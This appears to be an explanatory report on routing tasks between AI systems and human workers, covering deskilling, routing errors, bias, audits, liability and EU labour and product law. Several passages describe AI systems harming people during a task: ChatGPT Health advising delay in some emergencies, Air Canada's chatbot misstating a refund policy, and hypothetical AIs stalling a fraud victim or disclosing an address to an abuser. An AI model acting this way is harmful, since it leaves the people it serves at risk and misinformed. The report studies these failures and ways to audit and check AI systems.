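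Firms have a second reason to give workers practice when workers can change employers. If two firms pay the same market wage, workers prefer the one where they will learn more, so offering practice helps a firm recruit. This matters most for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill raises their future wages the most. A firm that gave its weakest workers the most practice may therefore switch to favoring its strongest. But workers can also take their skills to a competitor. If they give little weight to what a job teaches them, mobility makes firms provide less practice than they would if workers couldn't leave. Even if two firms are identical, one may train people while the other hires from the same pool of workers.

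Gig platforms are close to the worst case for recovering the cost of training. Suppose a new freelancer gets 82% of billing disputes right and improves steadily to 93% over 1,000 disputes. Each of those disputes costs the platform an average of $17.50, compared with $15 for the AI, so the training costs $2,500. After that, the freelancer saves the platform $3 per dispute, so it takes another 833 disputes to recover the $2,500. At 48 disputes a day, the platform breaks even after about 38 full working days. Many gig workers probably leave sooner or work only a few hours a week, and a platform that doesn't promise future work can't easily ask them to stay.

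The freelancer could pay instead, by accepting lower fees while learning. As Singh and colleagues note, economists have long argued that workers should bear the cost of skills they can take anywhere. But someone paid by the task may not be able to afford lower fees, and poor ratings from the learning period could stay on their record for years. They also can't practise if the router never offers them the work.

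A very large platform has somewhat more incentive to maintain workers' skills, because it draws on the same pool of people year after year. Alibaba, for example, would notice if the whole pool became less skilled, even if it didn't care about any one freelancer. A small marketplace can rely on other companies to train people, but this stops working if too many companies do the same.

### Beginners

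Beginners usually start with simple, standardized tasks, which are also the easiest to automate. At the support desk, a new employee would normally start with order-status tickets, move on to simple billing disputes and see complicated ones only later. The better router sends the first two kinds of ticket to AI, so a new employee would have to start with the complicated disputes.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing more capacity for entry-level work. Some read that the work was standardized, others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and put slightly more weight on human oversight. So employers may still want beginners, but for harder work than beginners used to do. The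 experiment measured survey answers, and actual hiring could differ.

The same managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years for both beginners and experienced workers, but more for beginners. Evidence on whether this is already happening is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite three studies in which employment or hiring of young people fell in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Sweden. A fourth, by Westby and others, found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience and problem-solving.

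However, Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home, and that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens when both are taken into account. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Arntz and others attributed most of the decline in Germany to the recession. Ando and others found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations across 110 economies, but not significantly more for junior positions than for senior ones. The studies measure different things (advertisements, hiring, employment and unemployment), so findings that hiring fell don't necessarily contradict findings about unemployment.

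Beginners who do get hired may still learn less. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a set of interviews about junior software developers, most participants said that learning through AI was faster but shallower than reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, and brought them only questions about business rules, project conventions and design. That could be an efficient use of seniors' time, but it could also mean they take longer to notice that a junior has misunderstood something basic.

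### Practice cases and AI-free time

Employers have several ways to keep people in practice. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI, and a requirement to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. These ideas are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they work.

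The Polish colonoscopy study casts doubt on AI-free days in particular. Nearly half of the examinations counted after the AI arrived were done without it, and detection still fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, that much AI-free work didn't prevent it. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's looks more promising, because it targets the habit linked to poor learning in the experiments with pupils and programmers.

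On a platform that routes whole tasks, the natural remedy is to reserve some cases for people even though the AI would be cheaper. Whether this pays depends on how often the AI fails and how much an error costs. For order-status tickets, giving people 30 a day costs an extra $66 a day. If a change like the courier's redesign happened again, people who had kept in practice would save the desk $840 a day, while people at 90% accuracy would save nothing. The reserve pays for itself only if such failures last more than about 27 days a year. Most desks would do better to accept the loss of skill and let people relearn when they have to.

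Fraud complaints are different. Suppose the AI's accuracy improves to 75%, which brings its cost to $50 per complaint, $5 less than a person's, and it takes them all. Reserving ten complaints a day for people would cost an extra $50 a day. Now suppose a new kind of scam cuts the AI's accuracy to 40%, which raises its cost to $120 per complaint. People who have kept in practice still get 80% right and cost $55, while those who haven't get 60% right and cost $95. Practice would save $4,000 on each such day, so it would be worthwhile if failures lasted more than about five days a year. The desk could also check whether the AI was still reliable by comparing its unreleased answers on the reserved cases with the staff's.

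Ten complaints a day may not be enough practice. By Huang and Vishnoi's formula, people who practise on 10% of cases keep 80% of their skill only if D is below about 0.03, far below the value of 2 in the paper's illustrations. An employer could check by testing staff on old tickets before and after a few months of reduced practice. Staff could also use old tickets for the practice itself. Working through a closed fraud complaint costs $15 in staff time and puts no customer at risk, and the worker can see the right answer immediately if someone established it at the time.

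A more ambitious router would treat practice as part of the value of an assignment. Tomašev and colleagues criticize current systems in which software assigns work to people for ignoring human welfare and long-term effects on society. Lost skill is one such effect, and a router could include it by adding a training value to the usual comparison:

give the task to a person if saving + training value > price of a place in the queue

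The saving is negative when the AI is cheaper. For a simple billing dispute it is −$7, so with an empty queue a beginner should get the dispute only if the practice is worth more than $7. Practice would be worth a lot to someone about to move on to complicated disputes, and close to nothing to a veteran who has handled thousands. Its value should also depend on what the person can learn from. Tsim and colleagues sort tasks by what the learner and the AI each know, and reserve some for teaching by a human expert because having an AI do them would harm the learner's development too much.

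That value is hard to estimate because the benefit appears months later, possibly at another company. A manager under pressure can also set it to zero without anyone noticing that day. A fixed quota is cruder but easier to enforce. It also stops the router from giving a struggling worker less and less practice, which produces the two outcomes in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

### When a lost skill is no loss

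Some of this concern may be misplaced, because people have always stopped practising skills that machines took over. Margondai and colleagues note that research on earlier technologies mostly points against lasting harm, and people and AI together are often more capable than people were before. If the AI answers order-status tickets better than any person, and a new employee could learn the task in a few days, a support desk loses almost nothing when its staff forget how to do it. Training people for years to do work that AI may soon do better could waste more of their time than deskilling does.

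This argument is strong for skills that are easy to relearn, but weaker for skills people use to judge the AI's work, because people who lose those skills can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. Brookings makes a related point that AI is less helpful in unusual medical and legal cases, where whether it helps at all depends largely on the user's expertise. The skills needed to handle fraud complaints at the support desk are probably somewhere in between.

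The loss of a skill can also hurt workers and other employers. Another employer may still pay for a skill that the desk no longer needs, so a sound decision for the desk can leave its employee worse off. A beginner who never learned to investigate fraud can't offer that skill elsewhere, and if most desks automate the same training tasks, a company that later needs an investigator may find that nobody has trained one.

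## What goes wrong when a task is sent to the wrong worker?

A routing error is an assignment that was worse than an available alternative, judged by what the operator could have known at the time. The table lists four kinds and, for each, the average extra cost per error at the support desk.

| Error | Example at the desk | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps a task it should pass on | The AI answers a complicated billing dispute | $33 |
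| The AI passes a task on too late | By the time a person takes over a fraud complaint, the customer is angry and the work takes 45 minutes instead of 30 | $7.50, plus lost goodwill |
| The AI passes on a task it could have done | A person answers a simple billing dispute | $7, plus the place in the queue |
| The task goes to an unsuitable person | A beginner who gets 65% right takes a fraud complaint while an experienced colleague is free | $30 |

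Routing errors that each cost little still matter when they are common. A filter that wrongly sent all 600 order-status tickets to people would waste $1,320 a day, as much as leaving 40 complicated disputes with the AI.

*Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash* (Tahir, 2025) describes how a chatbot on the US Social Security Administration's phone line intercepted a call from John McGing, who then couldn't reach a person. He was calling on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. The bot handled nearly 41% of calls that July. It answers 74 frequently asked questions, so someone with an unusual problem needs a way past it. One anecdote can't show how many callers got stuck like this.

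Medical triage can direct patients to too little care or too much. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises users how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended an appointment within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department, a delay that can be fatal. In 83 of 128 responses to cases suited to home care (65%), it recommended seeing a doctor, which wastes appointments.

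The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found much lower error rates for other tools, which rated 2–17% of cases as too mild and 8–29% as too serious. No study in the review attributed a serious injury or death to AI triage. The ChatGPT Health result therefore supports testing AI on conditions that worsen over several hours, but it is a poor estimate of how often AI misses emergencies.

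Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a trigger that depended on the wrong information. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the case also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on whether the patient needed to talk to someone.

The emotional escalations on Taobao are the clearest example of late handover. Wang and colleagues found that human help was much less effective there once frustration had built up. Public examples of work going to unsuitable people are scarcer, probably because bad matches inside a company are rarely visible outside it. The South Korean bank customers who used the lost-card line as a shortcut created a mild version of this problem themselves.

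### Bad assignments and bad luck

Even the worker who is better at a type of task will get some of those tasks wrong. People get 20 of the desk's 100 fraud complaints wrong, while the AI would get 40 wrong. If the AI's errors are independent of theirs, it would have got 12 of the 20 that people got wrong right. A router that sorts by type could not have picked out those 12, even though they look like routing errors in hindsight. A manager who reacted to them by moving all fraud complaints to the AI would double the number of errors.

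A task sent to the wrong worker can also be done correctly. If staff are free, giving a fraud complaint to the AI is a routing error even though the AI gets 60% of them right. The desk should therefore judge an assignment by its expected cost when the router made it, and use outcomes to check the estimates behind it.

The information available to a router depends on which data sources its designers connected. In the earlier example of refund disputes, a router without access to the payment log makes no errors by this standard when it sends every dispute to a person. If the designers could easily have connected the log, the mistake was in the system's design rather than in any single assignment.

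### Who gets the errors

An AI can be well calibrated overall while most of the routing errors fall on one group of customers. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on a batch of billing disputes and gets 95% of them right. Nine-tenths of the customers write standard English, and the AI gets 96% of their disputes right. The rest write in a dialect it handles badly, and it gets 86% of theirs right. A router with a 95% threshold releases every answer. For the smaller group, the AI costs an average of $14 per dispute and a person costs $12, so all of those assignments are errors. The operator could have found them by checking each group separately.

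Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested what happens when a model answers only the cases it is most confident about. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, skipping half the cases raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell.

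Letting models skip cases they were unsure about did not help every group, because confident errors clustered in the worst-served group. For example, a model may learn to detect fluid around the lungs by looking for the tube that doctors insert to drain it. It can then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't catch errors that the model makes confidently. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any skipping, skipping helped every group. They measured only the answers the models gave, so a badly served group could still do well overall if skilled people handled the skipped cases.

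Those people may have weaknesses too. Madras and colleagues argued that a router should defer to a person less often on cases from a group that person is biased against. In one simulation, they reversed 30% of a decision-maker's judgements about younger defendants in a dataset on reoffending. A router trained on these decisions learned to send that decision-maker fewer of the younger defendants' cases. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that Madras and colleagues' method for equalizing error rates between groups requires the router to know each person's group when it makes the decision. Many support desks don't hold that information about their customers.

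A router can also predict the wrong thing accurately. In one US case, software scored patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the score predicted medical costs, which the developers had used as a stand-in for medical need. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

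Obermeyer and colleagues report that patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race, so the score was well calibrated for cost and would have passed the usual checks. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The doctors' review raised the Black share of enrolled patients only slightly, to 19.2%, from the 18.3% expected if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

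A support desk would make the same mistake if it trained its router to predict complaints instead of errors. Customers who seldom complain would seem well served by the AI. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for spotting a badly chosen target. The researchers tried it on a sample of 1,024 patients from a similar dataset.

Recent studies mostly measure where AI fails different groups, and there is still little direct evidence on who gets through to a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people complete retail support tasks with an AI agent, which succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, it succeeded 52.1% of the time with the Standard American English speakers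 and 33.4% with the African American Vernacular English speakers, although there were only 22 people in the latter group. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so both success rates are out of date and the gap may have changed. A router that sorts by ticket type would have kept both groups with the AI. Testing with simulated customers, a common shortcut, could also hide the problem. Success rates with simulated customers differed from the real ones by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for the others.

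The signals that trigger a handover can also work better for some customers than for others. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), call-centre workers said that their software often failed to recognize strong accents or Cantonese. One said that its alerts about customers' tone responded only to volume and often mistook normal speech for a bad attitude. Most workers ignored the alerts. A router that relied on them would have sent loud customers to human workers and left customers who were furious but quiet with the AI.

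Being deferred to a human more often can be a disadvantage if human review is slower. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) discuss loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records. A model would be less certain about these applicants, so a neutral-looking threshold would send more of them to manual review, where they would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. The argument rests on hypothetical cases, and its strength depends on how slow and variable manual review is in practice.

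Deferring many cases of one kind may also make the people who review them less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three routers on chest X-rays, only about 3% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the AI kept 90% of all cases, the routers still deferred 38–48% of the rare ones. That may be sensible if the AI is bad at them, but it gives people an unbalanced mix of cases. In a separate experiment, 226 participants each classified 150 images of galaxies. Those whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a balanced set.

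Pesenti and colleagues suspect that a long run of the same answer made participants doubt themselves, as it does in multiple-choice exams. This explanation is tentative, and the task required no expertise. If it holds for professionals, a fraud investigator whose complaints are nearly all genuine might start rejecting some of the genuine ones. Telling investigators what proportion of complaints to expect to be genuine would be an easy precaution.

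### Why operators miss errors

Operators hear mainly about errors that someone reports, so mistakes in answers that nobody checks can stay hidden. Performance figures can make this worse. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) reports that 87% of callers who answered a survey said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey. Automation was handling almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. For automated calls, the agency reviewed transcripts and collected comments on its website, but neither produces a comparable success rate.

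The Social Security Administration's waiting times had a similar gap. Its "average speed of answer" counted callers who accepted the first callback offer as waiting zero minutes. The June 2025 average was 13.3 minutes, while callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The waiting times also left out 25 million calls that ended without service that year. The auditors found the published figures accurate, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed these omissions.

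### Random audits

A desk can find hidden errors by checking a random sample of the tickets its AI has answered. A person works out the right answer to each ticket without seeing the AI's answer, and the desk then compares the two. This estimates what Ruggieri and Pugnana call the selective error rate, the share of errors among the cases the system answered rather than abstaining.

The number of tickets needed for 95% confidence is roughly

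1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate and m is the margin of error. The AI gets 2% of order-status tickets wrong, so pinning that rate down to within one percentage point takes about 750 tickets. At 12 a day, that is about two months. If a check takes as long as answering the ticket, it costs $24 a day.

Large changes show up much faster. After the courier's redesign, the AI's error rate on these tickets rose to 20%. If the desk raised an alarm whenever a day's 12 tickets contained two or more errors, it would have a 73% chance of noticing the change on the first day. At the normal error rate, it would get a false alarm about once every six weeks.

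The checkers make mistakes too. People get 97% of order-status tickets right, slightly fewer than the AI. If their errors are independent, a checker would disagree with the AI on about 5% of tickets, and the checker would be wrong in about 60% of those disagreements. A desk that counted every disagreement as an AI error would report more than double the AI's true error rate. Someone has to settle each disagreement by checking with the courier or the customer.

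A random sample also contains few tickets from small groups. If 5% of customers speak a particular dialect, 750 audited tickets will include about 38 of theirs, which is too few to tell a 2% error rate from a 6% one. The desk would have to sample that group more heavily.

Rare, serious errors are the hardest to find. Suppose that in one order-status ticket in 10,000, the AI gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner. At 600 tickets a day, this happens about every 17 days. Auditing 12 tickets a day would catch a case about once every 2.3 years. Even if an audit of 750 tickets found no such errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or more than two cases a day.

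For dangers like this, the desk should check every ticket of the risky kind. If 30 tickets a day involve a change of address, checking them all would cost $60. Better still, the desk could require a person's approval before the AI discloses an address, since an audit finds the error only after the harm is done. Neither approach helps with a danger that nobody has thought of, so the desk also needs an easy way for customers and staff to report harm.

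### What a routing record must hold

Suppose the AI wrongly rejects a fraud complaint and the customer asks why no person looked at it. To tell whether the assignment was an error, an investigator needs to know what the router had in front of it. A useful record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI's confidence | 60% |
| Threshold at that moment | 57.5% |
| Tickets already waiting | 9 |
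| Alternatives | Ordinary worker, after a 90-minute wait; fraud specialist off duty |
| Rule set by | Support manager, with the date and version |

The router followed its rule correctly. With nine tickets ahead and others still arriving, a place in the queue cost $30, which was more than the $25 a person would save. If the queue had been empty, the threshold for a fraud complaint would have been 72.5%, and keeping this one would have been an error. An investigator who didn't know the queue length would probably conclude that the router had made that error. The investigator can use the last two entries to examine other decisions, such as why no specialist was working and whether the manager had underestimated the cost of a fraud error.

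The router should save these details when it makes the decision, because queue lengths and staff availability are hard to reconstruct months later. The record should also include the version of the AI model, since 60% confidence from one model may mean something different from 60% from the next. Detecting late handovers also requires recording the time of each warning sign and the time a person took over.

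Analysts can also check deferrals if the system keeps the AI's unreleased answers. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show that when a system stores both the AI's answer and the person's for a deferred task, an analyst can measure the effect of deferring that particular task, provided the right answer is known. If the system keeps only the person's answer, the analyst has to compare tasks just above the threshold with tasks just below it. With a fixed 90% threshold, for instance, the analyst would compare tickets at 89% confidence with tickets at 91%, and would learn little about tickets at 60%.

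When one AI agent passes work to another, which then hires a person, each handover needs its own entry in the log. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may act as an "unthinking router" that forwards a request without questioning it. If an agent drops the instruction "don't contact my former partner" at the second step and the log shows only the final assignment, the person who made the call would look responsible.

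## Who is responsible when routing causes harm?

Suppose a customer writes to the support desk at 9:00 because a thief is placing orders from her account, at $5 a minute. If a person took the complaint immediately, they would need 30 minutes to confirm the fraud and lock the account, and the customer would lose $150. Instead, the AI keeps the conversation for two hours, asking for order numbers and suggesting a new password. At 11:00 an alarm goes off and the router hands the case to a worker, who needs 45 minutes because the customer is angry and has to explain everything again. She loses $825, $675 more than if a person had taken the complaint at 9:00.

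At least five parties had a part in this. The model developer supplied an AI that wrongly judged it was making progress. The platform, here the company that sells the desk its routing software, built an alarm that reacts to angry words, but the customer stayed polite until 10:59. The business that runs the desk decided to send fraud complaints to the AI first. The worker took over at 11:00. The customer chose the chat instead of phoning and waiting 40 minutes for a person.

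The worker had the least control. The thief had spent $600 before the worker saw the case, and the other $75 of avoidable loss came from the extra 15 minutes that a late handover takes. The customer's choice made more difference, since phoning would have limited her loss to $350. But she could not have known that the chat would hold her complaint for two hours, so it would be unfair to blame her unless the website had told fraud victims to phone.

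The business had the most control, because it could have sent fraud complaints to people, changed the alarm or put more staff on duty. It is also the easiest party for the customer to pursue, since she has a contract with it and probably none with the platform or the developer. If the platform had promised the business timely alarms, the business could try to recover any compensation it paid her from the platform. The developer is the hardest to blame, because it sold a general-purpose model and had no say in how long the desk would let that model deal with a theft in progress.

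### Blame and the last person in the chain

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people often blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator barely controlled it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which involved a very late handover. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who misread the situation. The plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Yet the manufacturer already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft, and two of the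 three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes.

Elish notes that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. The same thing could easily happen in customer service. The alarm at the support desk also worked as designed, because it went off a minute after the customer's first angry message. If the desk tests only how quickly the alarm responds to anger, the worker will be the only one left to blame.

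The 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car fits the pattern too. Uber's software had failed to recognize her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking down before the crash, so she was not blameless, but she was the only one convicted.

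Elish picked these few famous disasters to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the problem is. Elish also writes about public blame rather than legal liability. In one of the article's own examples, the blame went to the manufacturer rather than the operators. This was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators couldn't have known that anything was wrong, and months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software before the public heard about it.

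A worker who receives a case late resembles the pilots more than the Therac-25 operators, because the worker can see that something is wrong but has little time to find out what. Customers usually rate a support chat at the end, when they are dealing with the worker, so the worker can get a bad rating for the AI's mistakes. On Taobao, ratings fell most in chats that workers took over after the customer had become frustrated with the AI. Alibaba apparently didn't tie workers' pay for those chats to quality, so the AI's mistakes would not have reduced their income.

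Employees also have some legal protection. In most legal systems, a customer can hold a company liable for mistakes its employees make at work, and the company is better able to pay. Freelancers are more exposed, since a company is generally less responsible for an independent contractor's mistakes. A freelancer can also lose future jobs over a bad rating, and has no manager to find out who caused it.

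### The case for a named person

There are still good reasons to keep someone responsible. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. If a developer, a platform, a manager and a worker share responsibility, each can blame the others. A person whose name is on a decision also has a reason to check it. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Flying has become much safer under that rule, although Elish credits automation for much of the improvement.

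But the named person doesn't have to be whoever handled the case last. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority as well as responsibility. By that standard, the support manager should answer for the rule that started fraud complaints with the AI, because the manager could have changed it. The worker should answer for what happened after 11:00, allowing for the state the case was in by then. If the worker had taken a ten-minute coffee break before opening the case, the worker would be at fault for the resulting $50 but not for the $675.

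Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade. On a support desk, that could mean the AI needs a named person's approval before it closes a fraud complaint or sends money. That person is only meaningfully responsible if they have time to read the case and are free to say no. Someone who has to approve 60 refunds an hour would take the blame for mistakes they had little chance to catch.

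### When a chatbot gives wrong information

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but got no refund.

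The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the right answer on the linked page. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

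The decision carries less authority than its fame suggests. As Business Law Today notes, it isn't a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without supplying a copy of them. A company with a better-prepared case might succeed, but the rule that a company is responsible for its own website seems unlikely to change.

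Later rulings reached similar conclusions in different situations. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible for a false report that its software had automatically generated and published about a company. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens applicants. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a platform whose software makes decisions for a business can sometimes be held responsible for them.

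None of these cases was about routing. *Moffatt* would help the fraud victim if the AI had told her that her account was safe and she had stopped worrying. If the AI only asked questions for two hours, her complaint is that the desk should have sent her to a person sooner. No court appears to have decided whether it is negligent in itself to leave a customer with an AI when a person was available and would probably have done better. She could argue that a reasonable business doesn't let software handle a theft in progress for two hours. The desk's own figures show that people handle fraud complaints more accurately than the AI, which would be useful evidence for her.

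### Does product liability reach a routing fault?

Someone harmed by a defective product often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this no-fault liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the old rules continue to cover earlier products. No court has applied the new rules yet.

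A router is software, so it can be a product under the directive. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. An alarm meant to bring a person into a dangerous conversation seems fairly similar.

But the fraud victim would still get nothing, because she lost only money. The directive compensates for death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover financial loss on its own, so it excludes most routing faults on a support desk, such as wrong refunds and missed deadlines.

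The directive is much more relevant to medical triage. If triage software told someone with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor within 48 hours, and that person suffered lasting harm, the injury would be of a kind the directive covers. The same is true of the AI that discloses a customer's new address to a violent former partner, if the partner then attacks the customer. The developer might argue that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The claimant might reply that the defect was in the software that produced the information, and it isn't clear who would win.

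Services as such are outside the directive too. If a router failed to detect an emergency, its software may be defective, but if it detected the emergency and put the patient behind 40 others because the hospital had cut its staff, the fault seems to lie in the service. Many cases will involve both, such as when a hospital manager sets a threshold too high in software that should never have allowed that setting.

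A business that builds its own router can be liable even if it never sells the router, because the directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer. If the business buys the router and the defect is in an AI model built into it, the injured person can claim against both the router's maker and the model's developer. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person.

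Two other provisions would help claimants in cases of late handover. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the injured person, so the maker of a faulty alarm probably couldn't pay less by blaming a worker at another company who took over late and did badly. A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to make the other side disclose relevant evidence, which could include the routing record.

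### The right to reach a person

A right to reach a person doesn't depend on proving fault. If the fraud victim had asked for a person at 9:00 and reached one 15 minutes later, she would have lost $225 instead of $825. California's new law, described earlier, aims for roughly that wait, but only at large companies.

In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would go further. It would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. It would also penalize companies that move call-centre jobs abroad, so it aims as much to protect jobs as to protect customers. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

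European Union law gives people a right to reach a human in several specific cases, but not in general. Since June 2026, consumers buying financial services online have had a right to human help when the seller uses tools such as chatbots. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other internet intermediaries to offer a way to contact them that doesn't rely only on automation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies more widely. It protects people from decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law allows them or the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

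An AI that rejected a fraud complaint worth a month's wages would probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A late handover to a worker probably wouldn't, because a person made the final decision. This leaves a gap, since the customer may have lost most of the money before that decision. Article 22 might still apply if the worker just approves the AI's rejection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily, and the same reasoning could apply to a recommendation that workers almost never overrule.

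All these rights help only customers who know they need a person. Someone who receives a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person.

### What workers can demand when software assigns their work

Routing can also harm the workers who don't get the tasks. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers companies that use automated monitoring or decision systems to organize paid work by individuals, at a customer's request and at least partly online. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of its rules on these systems also protect the self-employed.

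A freelance marketplace that assigns jobs by software fits this description well. No court has settled whether a retailer's own support desk also fits. The desk uses software to organize paid work too, but customers asking for help with a purchase may not count as ordering a service from the people who answer.

Where the directive applies, the company must tell workers what kinds of decisions the software makes, the main factors it uses and the weight each one has. It must do this by their first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever they ask. At the support desk, the company would have to tell a worker that the router uses their accuracy on past fraud complaints, and roughly how much this matters compared with their speed.

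Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision the software makes or supports, and talk to a contact person authorized to discuss it. They can request a review of more serious decisions, such as a refusal to pay, and the company must answer within two weeks. Only a human can suspend a worker or close their account. These rules would help a freelancer who lost work because of bad ratings on chats the AI had already spoiled, but only if the freelancer suspected this was the reason.

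Every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers. It must give this job to people with the training and authority to overrule the software, and it can't punish them for doing so. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the people given responsibility also have power and protection. For employees, the company must also assess health risks, including psychological ones, and must not use software in ways that put undue pressure on them. A router that gave an employee 13 fraud complaints a day could well raise the issue of undue pressure.

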